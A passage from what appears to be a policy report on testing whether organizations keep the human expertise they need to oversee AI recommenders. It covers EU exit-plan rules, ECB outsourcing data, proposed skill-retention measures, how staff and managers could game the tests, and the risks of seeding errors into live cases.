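Financial regulation offers a precedent for measuring how well an organization could manage without a system. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022) requires financial firms to be able to leave outside technology suppliers without disrupting their business, breaking rules or reducing the quality of their service. Firms must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

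The plans must also identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data. A more detailed regulation from the European Union (2024) also requires firms to test their continuity plans against severe but plausible disruptions, and to include outside suppliers' services where applicable.

Leaving a supplier can be very hard. The European Central Bank's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) analyzes data from the large banks that the ECB supervises. About 82% of these banks' spending on critical services from outside providers went to contracts that they considered difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. They also considered about 95% of these difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Together, the figures suggest that banks could not easily do either for about 78% of the spending.

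The 82% was up from 80% a year earlier, according to the ECB. These figures describe the end of 2023, before the new rules applied, so they don't show whether mandatory exit plans help. They are also the banks' own judgments, and a bank that had never tried to leave a supplier could be wrong in either direction.

An exit test would cover only part of what the lending agency needs. The agency might easily pass by switching to another vendor's recommender within a week, even if none of its officers could tell whether either system was right about market traders. To test its officers too, the agency should run some drills without a recommender.

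### The measures that Battu and Catrinescu propose

Battu and Catrinescu both propose measures that follow from their mathematical models. Battu would measure how people respond when something changes, whereas Catrinescu would measure whether the organization still gives people the work that builds expertise.

Besides counting the solutions people try and discard, Battu suggests recording how well people do unaided after the task has changed, how long they take to diagnose an unfamiliar failure and how fast they recover. A test would involve removing the AI from groups that had used it for different lengths of time, then giving them new kinds of problems. At the lending agency, officers could assess traders who take payments through an app whose records the officers have never seen, which, like the unexpected exercises the FAA advises, would test more than a routine.

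These tests measure the capacity fairly directly, but they take time to design, and no two unfamiliar problems are equally hard. If officers took three days to diagnose last year's fault and six to diagnose this year's, the second fault may have been harder. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by preparing two faults, giving each to half of the officers in the first year, and swapping them in the second.

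Catrinescu's measures are cheaper because an organization can calculate them mostly from records of who does what:

- The pipeline index measures how much unaided practice junior staff get on work the AI can't do, compared with before the AI arrived.
- Frontier capacity is the amount of senior staff time available for that work.
- Rebuild time is the number of years of unaided practice that an average junior would need to become a senior.

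In Catrinescu's main simulation, rebuild time grows from 4.9 years in 2022 to 9.0 in 2035. The 2035 figure depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to learn. If they learned 50% faster, it would fall to 6.0 years. Frontier capacity is also a flawed warning sign, because it falls when the AI learns to do more of the work, even if the organization keeps all its experts. For example, if an agency's recommender mastered seasonal income, the agency would appear to have lost capacity when it only needed less.

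In firms that delegate nearly all junior work to AI, Catrinescu expects the unaided performance of junior staff to collapse first. The time senior staff spend on unfamiliar work would fall next, and output would fall only after a major change. If that order is right, an organization should start by testing its recruits without AI. Neither Catrinescu nor Battu has validated any of these measures in real organizations, and Catrinescu notes that none of the three appears in management accounts today.

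Both sets of measures depend on good records, but Catrinescu believes most firms discard the corrections their experts make to AI output. Keeping these corrections would let the lending agency see which errors its officers catch and why. But a firm can also use such records to train the AI on its experts' judgment. In the simulation, a firm that does so loses 67% of its frontier capacity by 2035, compared with 41% for one that doesn't, partly because it needs fewer senior staff. The agency should decide in advance whether it is collecting corrections to monitor its officers' skill, to improve the model or both.

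### Gaming and cost

People who know that a number affects their pay or reputation will try to improve the number. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their projection scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. At the lending agency, officers could warn one another about seeded files, consult a private chatbot during an unaided test or list three stock alternatives on every application. Managers also have reasons to cheat, and they could choose easy errors or announce a drill a month ahead.

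The agency could make cheating harder by having someone outside the lending department design the tests and change them often. It could also report the share of seeded errors caught alongside the share of sound recommendations rejected, because an officer who rejects more files to catch more errors will usually reject more sound recommendations too. It could use the results to assess officers only as a group, which would remove much of the reason to cheat. Group results would also be more reliable, since each officer gets only a few tests.

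The tests take fairly little time compared with the harm a serious failure can do. If each seeded file takes an hour to prepare and half an hour to review, 100 of them take 150 hours a year. An unaided test on 690 files at half an hour each takes another 345 hours. In the earlier example of a recommender that misread app payments, each month of delay led to about 290 additional errors. The tests would be worth the time if they led the agency to shorten such a delay, but nobody has shown that they would.

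A small agency might not be able to afford to track all seven indicators. Seeded errors and unaided tests together would detect the decline that is hardest to see from outside. Counting the staff who could replace the system costs little once the agency has run an exercise.

### Seeded errors in live cases

Missing a gun image projected onto a bag's X-ray endangers nobody, because the bag doesn't contain that gun. The lending agency can't plant test errors as safely. If it changes a real applicant's recommendation from approval to refusal and the officer accepts it, the applicant will be turned away unless someone steps in.

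The agency could use invented applicants instead, but officers might recognize them when nobody answers the phone. It could also hold each altered file until a tester had restored the correct recommendation. If the agency seeded 100 errors a year and officers caught 60 of them, testers would have to intercept the other 40 wrong decisions. If testers missed 1% of those, someone would be harmed about once every two and a half years. Invented applicants or closed files are therefore a better choice unless officers can easily spot them.

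Seeding errors can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. People tend to miss things that occur rarely, and airports insert images of fake threats into X-ray scans partly to keep screeners alert. At the lending agency, adding 100 errors to the existing 500 raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 6%, so officers should behave much as usual. If the recommender made just ten errors a year, the same test would raise the total to 110. Officers would probably catch a larger share of them than usual, and the agency would overestimate its oversight. The agency must also remove every seeded file before it retrains the model, or the model could learn from them.

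Staff deserve to know that such tests take place, as the screeners in the airport study did, though not which cases are false. Some work is too urgent for live testing even with these precautions. A hospital shouldn't hide a correct warning of bleeding from a radiologist to see whether they find it unaided, because the delay could harm the patient. It could instead test radiologists on archived scans in a separate session, although those who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they do on an ordinary night shift.
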